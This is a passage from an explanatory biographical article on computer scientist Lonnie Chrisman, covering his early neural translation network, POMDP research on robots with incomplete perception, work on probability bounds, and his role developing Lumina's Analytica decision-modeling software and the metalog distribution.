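# Lonnie Chrisman's career in AI research, decision modeling and AI risk analysis

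## Education and an early neural network for translation, 1983 to 1991

Lonnie Chrisman (born 1965) is a computer scientist whose work centres on decisions under uncertainty. He received a doctorate in artificial intelligence from Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. As chief technical officer of Lumina Decision Systems, he heads the development of Analytica, a visual program for building quantitative models that represent uncertain quantities as probability distributions. In 2023 he co-wrote an Analytica model of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Most of the dates below come from the *Biography* page of Chrisman's website, which is the only source here for the earlier ones.

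- 1983: finishes high school in California
- 1985: associate degrees in mathematics and physics, Foothill College, Los Altos
- 1987: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, University of California, Berkeley
- 1987–88: graduate study in machine learning, Berkeley
- 1991 and 1996: master's degree and doctorate, Carnegie Mellon
- 1996–99: director of engineering, Lumina
- 1999–2002: software development manager, Ask Jeeves (a search company)
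- 2002–03: computational biologist in a research group at Stanford
- since 2003: chief technical officer, Lumina
- 2023: article on the AI risk model, with Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander

### From Foothill College to Carnegie Mellon

Chrisman grew up in Silicon Valley. By his own account, he built a home computer in seventh grade and had a professional programming job in eighth. The oldest item in the publication list in his *Presentations, Videos, Podcast interviews* is a joint paper on managing data about tissue samples in a microscopy laboratory. It dates from May 1983, the spring he finished high school.

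At Berkeley he was president of the local chapter of Eta Kappa Nu, the electrical engineers' honour society. In 1987 he won the Alton B. Zerby award for the most outstanding electrical engineering student in the United States. Lumina's website also mentions the award, but in the "About Me" text of Chrisman's own user account, which is hardly a separate source. He stayed at Berkeley for graduate work under Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote a standard AI textbook. At Carnegie Mellon his advisers were the roboticist Reid Simmons and the machine learning researcher Tom Mitchell.

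Chrisman's own pages give conflicting dates for when he started at Carnegie Mellon. In *Research*, he dates his graduate study there to 1987–1996, which leaves no room for the year at Berkeley. The biography is more specific, since it names his adviser at Berkeley. He probably started graduate school in 1987 and moved to Pittsburgh in 1988. He was there by May 1989, the date of a Carnegie Mellon technical report in his name.

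Chrisman came to focus on robots that perceive only part of their surroundings. This led him to probabilistic inference, which he calls the unifying component of his career. In this tradition, a probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent should believe something given what it knows. For example, a robot's program might assign 0.3 to a door being open. The door is either open or shut, so the number describes the robot's information about it.

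Bayes' rule gives the way to revise such a number when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E is known. Suppose the robot's sensor reports "open" 90 percent of the time when the door is open and 20 percent of the time when it is shut. An "open" reading then had a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, and the belief that the door is open rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The reading helps, but a sensor this unreliable leaves a good deal of doubt.

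Before that work, Chrisman (1989) studied how a learning program could detect that its built-in assumptions are wrong, in *Evaluating Bias During Pac-Learning*. These assumptions, called "bias", restrict the rules a program can learn. For instance, a program might consider only rules of the form "A and B and C". It needs some restriction to generalise from examples, but with this one it cannot represent the true rule if that rule is "A or B".

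The setting was Leslie Valiant's pac-learning ("probably approximately correct") framework. The learner sees random examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error rate is at most ε. This probability comes from the random choice of examples, not from anyone's degree of belief. The guarantee holds only if the program can express the true rule.

Chrisman proposed testing whether the program performs as promised and, if it doesn't, concluding that the bias is bad. A simple test is to try the learned rule on fresh examples. A rule that errs more than 5 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of getting all of 90 examples right (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099). Chrisman argued that any reasonable pac-learning algorithm can be converted into one that either returns an accurate rule or reports a bad bias, with the same 1 − δ reliability whether or not the bias is correct.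 After a report of a bad bias, the user knows not to trust the result but still lacks a better bias.

### Neural networks and Allen's translator

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a fixed range, often 0 to 1. Units between the input and output are called hidden units.

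Training sets a neural network's weights, which usually start at random values. For each example, the training program measures the error E between the network's output and the right answer, then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The new weight is w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Back-propagation computes the slopes ∂E/∂w efficiently, working backwards from the output layer. It set off a revival of neural network research in the mid-1980s, and researchers tried it on language, among other problems.

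Robert Allen, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, applied back-propagation to translation in 1987. For *Several Studies on Natural Language and Back-Propagation*, he generated 3,310 English sentences with their Spanish translations from a vocabulary of 31 English and 40 Spanish words. Every sentence was about somebody giving or offering something to somebody, as in "The grandfather offered the little girl a book". The network had 50 inputs because the longest English sentence had ten words and each word had a five-bit code. Shorter sentences left some inputs blank. The 66 outputs were divided into eleven six-bit slots for the Spanish translation.

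Allen held back 33 sentence pairs for testing. A network with three hidden layers of 150 units, after two million training presentations, got an average of 1.3 words wrong per test sentence. A network with no hidden layer got 4.6 wrong. The result is meaningful because Spanish puts adjectives and objects in different places from English, so a word-for-word mapping would not have been enough. Still, a typical translation contained a mistake, and the network could not handle English sentences of eleven or more words.

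At the end of the paper, Allen sketched another design in which one network would learn to reproduce English sentences, another would learn to reproduce Spanish ones, and a trained link would connect their hidden layers. The early results were poor, apparently because the two networks learned features that did not match. Allen was already looking at variations that interleaved the training. Chrisman, whose paper cites Allen's, set out to solve a very similar problem.

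### One code for two languages

By then, Pollack had described a possible solution to the length problem in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*. His recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) is a network that learns to compress trees or sequences of varying size into vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers) and to rebuild the originals from them.

James Hammerton's doctoral thesis, Hammerton (1998), *Exploiting Holistic Computation*, explains the procedure. In the version for sequences, the input layer has one bank of units for a word and another for a code that stands for everything read so far. Take the sentence "You are not angry", which comes from Chrisman's own data:

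1. The word bank receives "you" and the other bank receives all zeros, the code for an empty sequence. The hidden layer computes a vector, h₁.
2. The program copies h₁ into the second bank and puts "are" into the word bank. The hidden layer now computes h₂, which has to stand for "you are".
3. The same step with "not" gives h₃, and with "angry" it gives h₄. This last vector is the code for the whole sentence, and it is no longer than h₁ was.

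Decoding reverses this process and recovers the words from last to first. The output half of the network takes h₄ and produces the last word, "angry", together with an approximation of h₃. Feeding that approximation back into the hidden layer yields "not" and an approximation of h₂, and the steps repeat until the empty code appears.

The network learns to reproduce its input, which at each step is a word and the earlier code. Because the hidden layer is smaller than the input, the network has to find a compressed form. Long sequences are hard for such a network because each decoding step starts from the slightly wrong output of the step before.

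These codes appealed to researchers because a program might operate on a whole sentence at once without unpacking it, which they called holistic computation. David Chalmers had demonstrated this in 1990 by training a RAAM on active and passive sentences built from five names and five verbs, then training a separate network to turn the code for "John loves Helen" into the code for "Helen is loved by John". According to Hammerton, it succeeded on 83 percent of new cases.

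Chrisman (1991), in *Learning Recursive Distributed Representations for Holistic Computation*, called this transformational inference and saw a weakness in the way the RAAM learns its codes without regard to their later use. He wrote in a longer abstract of the same work that the step from one code to the other could therefore become arbitrarily complex, and so very difficult to learn. His alternative, confluent inference, has the network learn the codes and the task together.

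The translation network was a dual-ported RAAM, two RAAMs that shared a single hidden layer. One side had an encoder and a decoder for English, and the other had a pair for Spanish. In training, each side first processed its own version of a sentence until it had a complete code. The network then propagated the error from the outputs of one side back to the inputs of the other, so the English encoder's weights changed whenever its code failed to decode into the right Spanish, and the Spanish encoder's weights changed in the same way. After training, one vector represented both sentences. To translate English into Spanish, the program encoded a sentence with the English side and decoded it with the Spanish side. The same weights also handled Spanish to English.

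Chrisman's experiment used a new architecture on a small set of sentences. Luong, Cho and Manning (2016), in a tutorial on neural translation, report 216 pairs of simple English and Spanish sentences, about a fifteenth of Allen's collection. Chrisman's abstracts describe a demonstration but give no accuracy figure, and neither does Hammerton, so these sources provide no result to compare with Allen's 1.3 wrong words.

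Hammerton doubted that the result should be called "holistic". If the English and Spanish codes are identical, the code does not change between encoding and decoding, so the encoders and decoders do all the translating, one word at a time. He thought confluent inference was better described as a way to learn codes suited to a purpose. His point seems right about holistic computation, but it matters less for translation, because the field later adopted more or less the same plan, in which an encoder produces a code and a decoder turns it into another language.

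In 1994, Imre Balogh raised another doubt after examining Chalmers's network. He found that separate groups of units mostly held separate words, so the code was less of a blend than people had supposed. He expected the same of Chrisman's network, though his direct evidence came from Chalmers's.

### Between Allen and modern translation systems

In 1997 Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco simplified the design. Chrisman's network had to learn both encoding and decoding for each language. Forcada and Ñeco kept only an encoder for the source language and a decoder for the target language, and trained the pair directly on translation, so the network no longer had to reproduce its input sentence. They called the design recursive hetero-associative memory. Computers of the time could not train such systems on large collections of text, and statistical methods without neural networks came to dominate machine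 translation.

Purely neural translation returned in 2013 and 2014 with a familiar weakness. Koehn, in *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), writes that the new models gave reasonable translations of short sentences but "fell apart with increasing sentence length". They too passed the source sentence through a fixed-size code. Researchers addressed this with attention, which lets the decoder look back at the source sentence and reweigh its parts for each new word. The transformer, introduced for translation in 2017 and now the basis of most large language models, has an encoder and a decoder that are both built from attention.

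Chrisman's network had no attention mechanism. It also did not estimate how probable a translation was, whereas modern systems assign a probability to each possible next word and search for a likely sentence. Modern networks are also far larger. One of the networks that Hammerton trained in the 1990s, with 52 inputs, 39 hidden units and 52 outputs, had about 4,000 connections, while the larger of the original transformers had 213 million weights.

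Chrisman writes that Wikipedia credits him as "the second person ever to attempt neural machine translation", but Wikipedia's article on the subject doesn't go that far. It describes Allen's experiment and then Chrisman's work building on it in 1991, without ranking them. A reader could infer "second" from that order, and Luong and colleagues also go straight from Allen to Chrisman, under the heading "Neural MT: The Bronze Age". However, neither account rules out other early attempts.

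Chrisman was not alone in applying neural networks to translation in 1991. *Neural Network Models*, a bibliography of machine translation research, lists among the early neural work a conference paper from that year by Alex Waibel and five colleagues on JANUS, a speech translation system. JANUS combined neural networks with symbolic methods, so whether it counts depends on how strictly "neural" is defined. Chrisman's article reached the journal *Connection Science* on 16 July 1991, and an earlier version came out the same year as technical report CMU-CS-91-154, so any ranking within 1991 rests on a difference of months.

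Elsewhere on his site, Chrisman describes the work as "one of the earliest attempts at neural language modeling". "Language modeling" now usually means predicting the next word, which a RAAM does not do, so "neural translation" would be the accurate term. In 1995 and 1996, other researchers adopted the paper's method of confluent inference for parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar.

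## Research on agents with incomplete perception, 1991 to 1996

At Carnegie Mellon, Chrisman worked mainly on robots with incomplete and unreliable perception. His 1992 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* illustrates the difficulty with a robot that can see only forward. The robot should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it. The view ahead is the same either way, so a program that chooses actions from the current view alone will get one of the two cases wrong.

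### Perceptual aliasing and belief states

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two situations look the same to an agent's sensors but call for different actions. Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard introduced the term in 1991 and showed that the problem destabilises reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of values Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program moves the entry towards what has just happened:

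new Q(s, a) = (1 − β) × Q(s, a) + β × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate β sets the size of the step. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that backing up earns 10 points when the charger is there and loses 10 when it isn't, and that the two cases are equally common. A robot that can't tell them apart has one table entry for both, and that entry stays near 0 however long the robot practises.

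McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* reviews several ways to handle ambiguous situations. Whitehead's algorithm avoided them altogether, which works only if actions have predictable results and some route to the goal is free of such situations. A robot can also choose actions at random in ambiguous situations, but it wanders if they are common. Or it can remember its last few observations, but the number of combinations to learn about grows quickly. With ten possible observations, a memory of the last five already gives 100,000 combinations.

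Chrisman instead had the robot keep probabilities for the things it could not see. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting over time when the true state of the world shows only through incomplete or noisy observations. It consists of:

- a set of possible states, such as "charger behind" and "no charger behind"
- a set of actions
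- the probability p(j | i, a) that action a takes the world from state i to state j
- the probability q(y | j) of observing y in state j
- a reward or cost for each action in each state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the world got there.

The agent maintains a belief state b, the probabilities it assigns to each possible state, given what it has done and observed. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, gives the rule for updating it. After action a and observation y, the new belief in state j is

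b′(j) = q(y | j) Σᵢ p(j | i, a) b(i) / Σₖ q(y | k) Σᵢ p(k | i, a) b(i).

The sum over i predicts where the action has led. The factor q(y | j) then adjusts the prediction according to how likely the observation is in state j, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied after a prediction step. The belief state contains everything in the robot's history that matters for its next decision, so the robot doesn't need to store the history itself.

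For example, suppose the robot has a crude rear sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and it starts with a 50 percent belief that the charger is there. One reading of "charger" raises the belief to (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 70 percent. A second, independent reading that agrees raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), about 84 percent. If both readings came through the same dirty lens, the second would add less evidence because their errors would be related. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody takes the charger away before the robot moves, the prediction step lowers the belief from 84 to 76 percent without any new reading.

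### Planning what to sense

According to Chrisman, sensing often took a robot as long as moving did. In *Sensible Planning*, Chrisman and Simmons (1991) therefore treated sensing as an action with a cost and considered it rational when the expected benefit of the information outweighed that cost.

In the charger example, backing up at a belief of 50 percent is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points, the same as staying put. If the robot takes a reading first, half the time the sensor indicates a charger, which raises the belief to 70 percent and makes backing up worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The other half of the time, the robot stays put and gets 0. The reading is therefore worth 2 points on average, and the robot should take it if the penalty for taking it is less than 2 points.

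One more reading would have no value, even though it might raise the belief to 84 percent. It would either confirm the choice the robot was already going to make or return the belief to 50 percent, where both options are equally good.

A planner that considers every sensing operation as well as every movement may have vastly more plans to compare. Chrisman and Simmons avoided this by using only what they called a static sensing policy, in which the robot sensed at fixed intervals, typically at the start of each decision cycle. They gave up some flexibility and aimed for nearly optimal plans.

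Chrisman says this paper is believed to be the first published in AI to use a POMDP. He mentions one unpublished predecessor, Sven Koenig's master's thesis at Berkeley. Elsewhere he says only that the paper was "one of the earliest uses".

The model came from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. White's *A Survey of Solution Techniques for the Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* covers methods that appeared after an earlier survey in 1982. It describes the model as one in which observations may be noisy, costly or both, which fits a robot whose sensing is costly. The abstract of the 1991 paper mentions only the "Markov Decision Process paradigm", without "partially observable". The fuller term appears in the title of Chrisman's March 1992 symposium paper, *Planning for closed-loop execution using partially observed Markovian decision processes*. Calling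 the work "one of the earliest" therefore seems safe, but the only support for "first" is Chrisman's own statement.

### Learning a model from experience

A planner of this kind needs to have the probabilities in advance. Chrisman's 1992 method had the robot learn them, and also work out for itself how many states to distinguish. The title calls this the "perceptual distinctions approach" and the abstract the "predictive distinctions approach". Bowyer describes a cycle that goes roughly as follows:

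1. The robot acts for a fixed number of steps with its current model, however crude, and records each action and observation.
2. The program adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the record, and repeats the adjustment until they hardly change.
3. The program checks whether the model lacks a state that it needs. If so, it splits an existing state in two and fits the probabilities again.
4. The robot goes back to acting, with the improved model.

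The second step adapts the forward-backward method for hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces noisy observations. The method works through the record in both directions, so later observations help identify earlier states. For instance, a robot that bumps into a charger learns something about where it was a moment before. Chrisman's version keeps separate transition probabilities for each action.

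Because the program can't observe the states, it counts fractions of transitions. Roughly, if the robot was in state i with probability 0.6 before backing up and in state j with probability 0.5 afterwards, the program adds 0.3 to its count of transitions from i to j. It then divides the counts by their totals to get the new probabilities.

To find missing states, the program compares two batches of experience that the robot collected under somewhat different conditions. If a state in the model is a single state, the same action should lead to the same mix of results in both batches. Suppose that backing up reached the charger 60 times out of 100 in one batch and 40 times out of 100 in the other. A chi-squared test, which measures how unlikely such a difference would be by chance alone, gives a value of 8. This is above 3.84, the threshold at the 5 percent level that Chrisman used, so the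 program would treat this as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters, and split the state.

To choose an action, the program weights values by the belief state:

Q(b, a) ≈ Σᵢ b(i) V(i, a)

V(i, a) is the learned value of action a in state i. With the points from the charger example and a belief of 84 percent, backing up scores 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 = 6.8. After each action, the program updates V(i, a) for every state i, with a step of β × b(i) instead of β. When the robot is certain of its state, the method is ordinary Q-learning.

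Chrisman tried the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to dock at two space stations. McCallum reports that some of the sensors were wrong 30 percent of the time and that, depending on the action, 20, 30 or 70 percent of attempts failed and left the craft in a random state. The program still learned an optimal policy (a rule for which action to take in each situation), so the method could handle a lot of noise, at least in a small simulated world.

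The program also created many more states than the task required. The 5 percent threshold probably contributed to this. A test with that threshold flags about one sound state in twenty by chance, and the program ran it repeatedly. Exploration was another weakness, because the program could mistake a part of the world it had never visited for a familiar one that looked the same.

Chrisman ended the paper with what he called the utile-distinction conjecture, a question about the surplus states. If a robot can see a block's colour but doesn't need it for its task, can it leave colour out of its model and still learn the useful distinctions? McCallum addressed this question in 1993 with a method called utile distinction memory.

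McCallum's later method, nearest sequence memory, dropped the model. It stores the raw sequence of actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, it finds earlier moments whose preceding history best matches the latest events, then averages the values from those moments. On the docking task, McCallum's method learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, compared with almost 8,000 for Chrisman's.

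McCallum's explanation is convincing. While a model still has the wrong states, the program assigns new experience to those states and can't reuse it after a split. Raw records can be reinterpreted later. However, McCallum's policy was not quite optimal, apparently because the method could not distinguish noise from real differences between histories. Chrisman's slower method might still be preferable when extra steps are easy to run, as in a simulation.

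Another criticism is that when the program chooses an action, it weighs the robot's present doubt but ignores the doubt that will remain later. Bowyer notes that this makes the approximation poor at gathering information. Turning round to look for the charger, for example, brings no immediate reward and helps only by improving later decisions. This is an odd gap after the 1991 paper, which was about when to look. The reason was probably that a better method would need more computation. Chrisman's formula takes a single weighted sum per action, while an exact solution has to plan over all possible belief states. Bowyer points out that even for a limited number of steps this problem is PSPACE-complete, a class for which no efficient general method is known.

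*Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) traces a line of work from Chrisman's paper through utile distinction memory to a hidden Markov version by Wierstra and Wiering. It wrongly presents the POMDP as a product of this work, since the model was already in use in operations research. Daw, Courville and Touretzky also cited Chrisman's paper in a 2006 neuroscience article on theories of the dopamine system. Learning a POMDP from experience is still a research problem, and *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) is a recent attempt at it.

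### A lunar rover

Chrisman also worked on a physical robot, a prototype wheeled rover for the Moon. Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues report in *Experience with Rover Navigation for Lunar-Like Terrains* (1995) that their system had driven it autonomously for more than a kilometre over natural outdoor terrain. The system built maps from stereo cameras and used them to steer round nearby obstacles. Chrisman is the third of twelve authors.

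*Mixed-Mode Control of Navigation for a Lunar Rover* (Simmons, Krotkov and colleagues, 1995) describes a scheme in which a human operator could share the driving with the rover. The rover used its maps and a detailed model of the vehicle to estimate how passable various paths were, then combined these estimates with the operator's recommendations to set a steering angle and speed. The operator could say where to go without having to spot every rock. Chrisman's list of publications includes a 1996 paper with Simmons, Lars Henriksen and Greg Whelan that continued the work on obstacle avoidance.

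### Lower and upper probabilities

A POMDP needs an exact number for every probability, but sometimes the evidence doesn't determine that number, or finding it would take too long. Lower and upper probabilities can be used instead to bound the probability of an event. One way to obtain them is to find the smallest and largest probability the event has among all the probability distributions that fit the evidence. Unlike meta-uncertainty, which puts a probability distribution over the estimate, the bounds don't make any value between them more likely than another.

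When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each distribution in the set, and the smallest and largest resulting probabilities become the new bounds. In *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, a paper for an August 1996 conference, Chrisman showed that this procedure has a strange effect on events that should be unrelated.

Chrisman worked out probability bounds for every combination of outcomes from two unrelated coins, each with an unknown probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of two heads, for instance, is between 1/16 and 9/16. If the first coin lands heads, the bounds for the second widen from 1/4–3/4 to 1/8–7/8, even though the first result should reveal nothing about the second coin.

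The cause is that the bounds also admit distributions in which the coins are linked. One of these is:

| First coin | Second coin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/16 |
| heads | tails | 7/16 |
| tails | heads | 3/16 |
| tails | tails | 5/16 |

Here the second coin lands heads with probability 1/4 overall, which is within the original bounds. But when the first coin lands heads, the second does so with probability (1/16) / (8/16), or 1/8.

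Chrisman proved that the problem is general. If A and B are independent, learning B should leave the bounds on A unchanged, and the bounds on "A and B" should be the products of the separate bounds. These two requirements conflict when the bounds satisfy a technical condition called 2-monotonicity, unless B has an exact probability or the lower bound on A is 0 or 1. Researchers usually assume 2-monotonicity because it gives exact formulas. The coin bounds are not 2-monotone, but Chrisman proved a second theorem that covers them.

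Chrisman concluded that such intervals should represent the effect of simplifying a model. Many researchers used them to express ignorance, which he thought an ordinary probability does better. Suppose a person's full beliefs about two coins give 7/16 to two heads, 7/16 to two tails and 1/16 to each mixed result. The coins tend to agree, and after one head the chance of another is 7/8. To simplify the calculation, the person models the coins as independent and keeps only bounds. Those bounds must also allow for the opposite case, in which the coins tend to differ and the chance is 1/8. The range of 1/8 to 7/8 is then exactly right, and its width indicates how much precision the person lost by simplifying.

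This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems. If the set contains only distributions in which the coins are independent, the bounds for the second coin stay at 1/4–3/4, as they should. But bounds on events can't describe this set, so a program would have to store something more complicated. Luis de Campos and Juan Huete had also proposed a weaker definition of independence, under which independent evidence merely adds no information, and widening bounds are compatible with that. Chrisman's result does rule out using the bounds alone as a complete record of what someone believes, if that person also wants to treat facts as independent in the usual sense.

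### The doctoral thesis

The thesis is also about approximation, in this case in models with continuous variables such as position or temperature. Chrisman lists it as *Approximation of Graphical Probabilistic Models by Iterative Dynamic Discretization and Application to Time-Series Segmentation*, dated September 1996. The best-known graphical models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows connecting variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

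Discretisation divides a continuous variable's infinitely many values into a finite number of intervals so that they fit in a table. Coarse intervals lose detail, but fine ones make the tables enormous. If five variables point to a sixth and all six have ten intervals, the sixth variable's table has a million entries.

Iterative discretisation generally starts with coarse intervals and adds detail where the probability is concentrated. For example, locating a rover on a 100-metre track to within 10 centimetres takes 1,000 equal intervals. A program could instead use ten intervals of 10 metres, divide the most likely one into ten, and divide the most likely of those into ten again. This takes 30 intervals in total if the evidence clearly favours one interval each time. If it favours two distant places, the program has to refine both. Time-series segmentation, the application in the title,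 means dividing a sequence of measurements into stretches that behave differently, such as a rover's motor current on flat ground and on a slope.

Chrisman also developed a hybrid method for Bayesian networks, especially those with continuous variables. It combined random sampling with propagation, which passes probabilities from one variable to the next along the network's connections.

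## Lumina Decision Systems and the Analytica software, 1996 to the present

In 1996, the year he finished his doctorate, Chrisman joined Lumina Decision Systems as director of engineering. According to Lumina, Max Henrion and Brian Arnold had started the company in 1991. Lumina's *Meet the team* lists Henrion as the originator of Analytica and Chrisman as the head of its engineering and development.

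Analytica grew out of Demos, a program that Henrion wrote at Carnegie Mellon. While working on a doctorate in public policy there, he noticed that analysts almost never mentioned how uncertain the numbers were in the cost-benefit analyses behind important decisions. In his thesis, he put a value on correcting this omission and called it the expected value of including uncertainty.

For example, suppose the drive to an airport takes an hour on average. A traveller who plans with only that average might miss half of all flights. If each missed flight costs $400, the average cost is $200 per trip. Leaving half an hour earlier costs $20 in lost time but might cut the risk to 5 percent, reducing the average total cost to $40. If that is the best departure time, including the uncertainty is worth $160 per trip.

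### Elicitation tools, Ask Jeeves and gene regulation

Chrisman says he spent part of 1997 at a non-profit organisation closely affiliated with Lumina, building web tools for elicitation, the process of questioning experts to turn what they know into probability distributions. The tools were meant to counter overconfidence, which makes experts' ranges too narrow, and anchoring, which draws their estimates toward the first number they hear. He says the application won a prize for its user interface at a health informatics conference.

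Anchoring can be very strong. In the Lumina blog post *Estimating US Deaths from COVID-19 Coronavirus in 2020* (2020), Chrisman describes an experiment at a San Francisco museum. The researchers asked some visitors whether the tallest redwood was more or less than 1,200 feet tall, and asked others whether it was more or less than 180 feet. The two groups' average guesses differed by 562 feet, more than half the gap between the anchors.

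Chrisman also worked on programs that applied decision analysis to everyday choices, such as which product to buy. Ask Jeeves bought this technology, but not Lumina itself, in April 1999. The contract, available as FindLaw's *Asset Purchase Agreement* (1999), covers two prototype shopping advisors, one for digital cameras and one for laptops, with models written in Analytica. Lumina and its shareholders received $700,000 and 450,000 Ask Jeeves shares. The stated price of $812,500 implies that the parties valued the shares at 25 cents each.

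Henrion and Chrisman both went to work for Ask Jeeves. In December 1999 the company launched an advisor on a consumer electronics site, according to Widescreen Review's *ETown.com Enlists Ask Jeeves To Deliver First Consumer Shopping Advisor* (1999). The advisor asked shoppers questions such as how big their room was, weighted the answers and scored competing products. In the simplest version of such a method, a shopper's answers might give sound quality a weight of 0.7 and price a weight of 0.3. A receiver rated 9 for sound and 4 for price would then score 7.5, and one rated 5 for sound and 9 for price would score 6.2.

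According to Lumina's *Helping consumers online choose a credit card*, the advisor helped hundreds of thousands of people at companies including VISA and Nike. Chrisman, Henrion and Zac Robinson filed for a patent on an automated decision advisor in 2001 and received it in 2006.

Chrisman lists himself as lead designer, architect and engineering project manager of two of the three products in Ask Jeeves's corporate division. The second, Answers from Databases, took questions in English and searched a retailer's product database. One of his examples is a request for colour laser printers that can hold 500 sheets, which a program has to turn into conditions on printer type, colour and paper capacity. Chrisman says the product worked quite well because the subject was so narrow.

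In 2002 he returned to research in Pat Langley's group at the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise, then at Stanford. The group wanted to learn which genes in a cell switch others on or off. Data alone are often not enough to determine this, because when two genes become active together, either might influence the other, or both might respond to a third. Chrisman combined experimental data with existing biological knowledge, using models similar to Bayesian networks.

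He used Metropolis-Hastings algorithms to weigh the evidence for a hypothesis. Such a program generally starts with one candidate network and proposes a small change, such as adding an arrow. It accepts the change if the new network is more probable given the data and prior knowledge. If the new network is only a third as probable, it accepts the change one time in three (assuming it proposes changes equally often in both directions). Over a long run, the share of time the program spends on each network approaches that network's probability. If gene A regulates gene B in 80 percent of the run, that hypothesis gets a probability of about 80 percent.

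Chrisman's publications from this period include a 2003 conference paper on using biological knowledge in such evaluations and a 2004 journal article, with Stephen Bay and two others, on temporal aggregation bias, which can arise when measurements are too far apart. If one gene activates another within minutes but the laboratory takes samples every hour, the two seem to change at the same time. Chrisman returned to Lumina in 2003 as chief technical officer and has held that post since.

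### How Analytica works

An Analytica model starts as an influence diagram, in which nodes represent variables or decisions and arrows show what influences what. The user then defines each node with a number, a table, a probability distribution or a formula. In a large model, a node can contain its own diagram.

Chrisman's 2020 post includes a model small enough to work by hand. It estimates US deaths from COVID-19, with arrows running from four inputs to one result:

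deaths = population × share infected × share of those who get sick × share of those who die

He tried it on a suggestion he had heard repeatedly, that the virus had already spread widely but made few people ill. With a population of 330 million, 20 percent infected, 2 percent of those sick and 2 percent of the sick dying, the result is 26,400 deaths. (The post gives 24,000, apparently a slip.)

The second input was little more than a guess, so Chrisman replaced it with a list of five values. Analytica carries a list like this through every formula that depends on it, and the user doesn't have to rewrite or copy anything. With the other inputs fixed, the results are:

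| Share of infected people who get sick | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2% | 26,400 |
| 5% | 66,000 |
| 10% | 132,000 |
| 25% | 330,000 |
| 50% | 660,000 |

If the user also lists three possible death rates, the result becomes a grid of 15 numbers. Lumina calls this feature "intelligent arrays". In an ordinary spreadsheet, the user would have to copy the formula into every cell and keep the copies consistent. A modeller writing for INFORMS (2008), the professional association for operations research, recalled that spreadsheet models grew until only their author understood them.

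The inputs can also be probability distributions. Analytica then uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Three draws might look like this:

| Infected | Sick | Dying | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 9,900 |
| 30% | 2% | 1% | 19,800 |
| 25% | 4% | 3% | 99,000 |

The median of these results is 19,800, but one bad case pulls the mean up to 42,900. When Chrisman ran the model with distributions around his original values, the median was 16,600 deaths and there was a 1 percent chance of more than 100,000, a risk that the single figure of 26,400 did not show.

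Estimating the probability of a rare outcome requires many draws. With 1,000 draws, an estimated probability of 1 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and 100,000 draws reduce this to about 0.03. But more draws can't correct a bad assumption. If the program draws the inputs independently, for instance, it will sometimes combine a very high infection rate with a very high rate of illness. That combination makes little sense in this scenario, which assumed that many infections had gone unnoticed because so few people got sick.

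### The metalog distribution

To enter an uncertain quantity, an expert usually has a few percentiles in mind and no particular curve. The metalog distribution, which the consultant Tom Keelin published in 2016, fits a smooth curve to such numbers. It works with a quantile function M(y), which gives the value that the quantity has a probability y of staying below. The three-term version is

M(y) = a₁ + a₂ ln(y / (1 − y)) + a₃ (y − 0.5) ln(y / (1 − y)).

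Here a₁ is the median, a₂ mainly sets the width and a₃ makes one tail longer than the other. Chrisman's post describes a project with a 10 percent chance of costing less than $61 million, an even chance of costing more or less than $100 million, and a 10 percent chance of costing more than $170 million. Putting these three points into the formula gives three linear equations, whose solution is a₁ = 100, a₂ ≈ 24.8 and a₃ ≈ 17.6. The curve gives a 1 percent chance of a cost above $254 million, which the expert never had to estimate directly.

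The formula also suits Monte Carlo simulation, because a program only has to draw a random y between 0 and 1 and calculate M(y). But it can produce impossible values, such as a cost of about −$11 million at y = 0.001 in this example. A version with a lower bound prevents this by applying the formula to the logarithm of the distance from the bound. Some combinations of coefficients do not give a valid distribution, so the user has to check them.

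*The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form* (Keelin, Chrisman and Savage, 2019) applied the metalog to the old problem of summing lognormal variables, whose logarithms follow the bell curve. Lognormals suit skewed quantities such as fire damage, where most losses are small and a few are enormous. An analyst may need the total damage from three, five or eight fires, but nobody knows an exact formula for such a sum.

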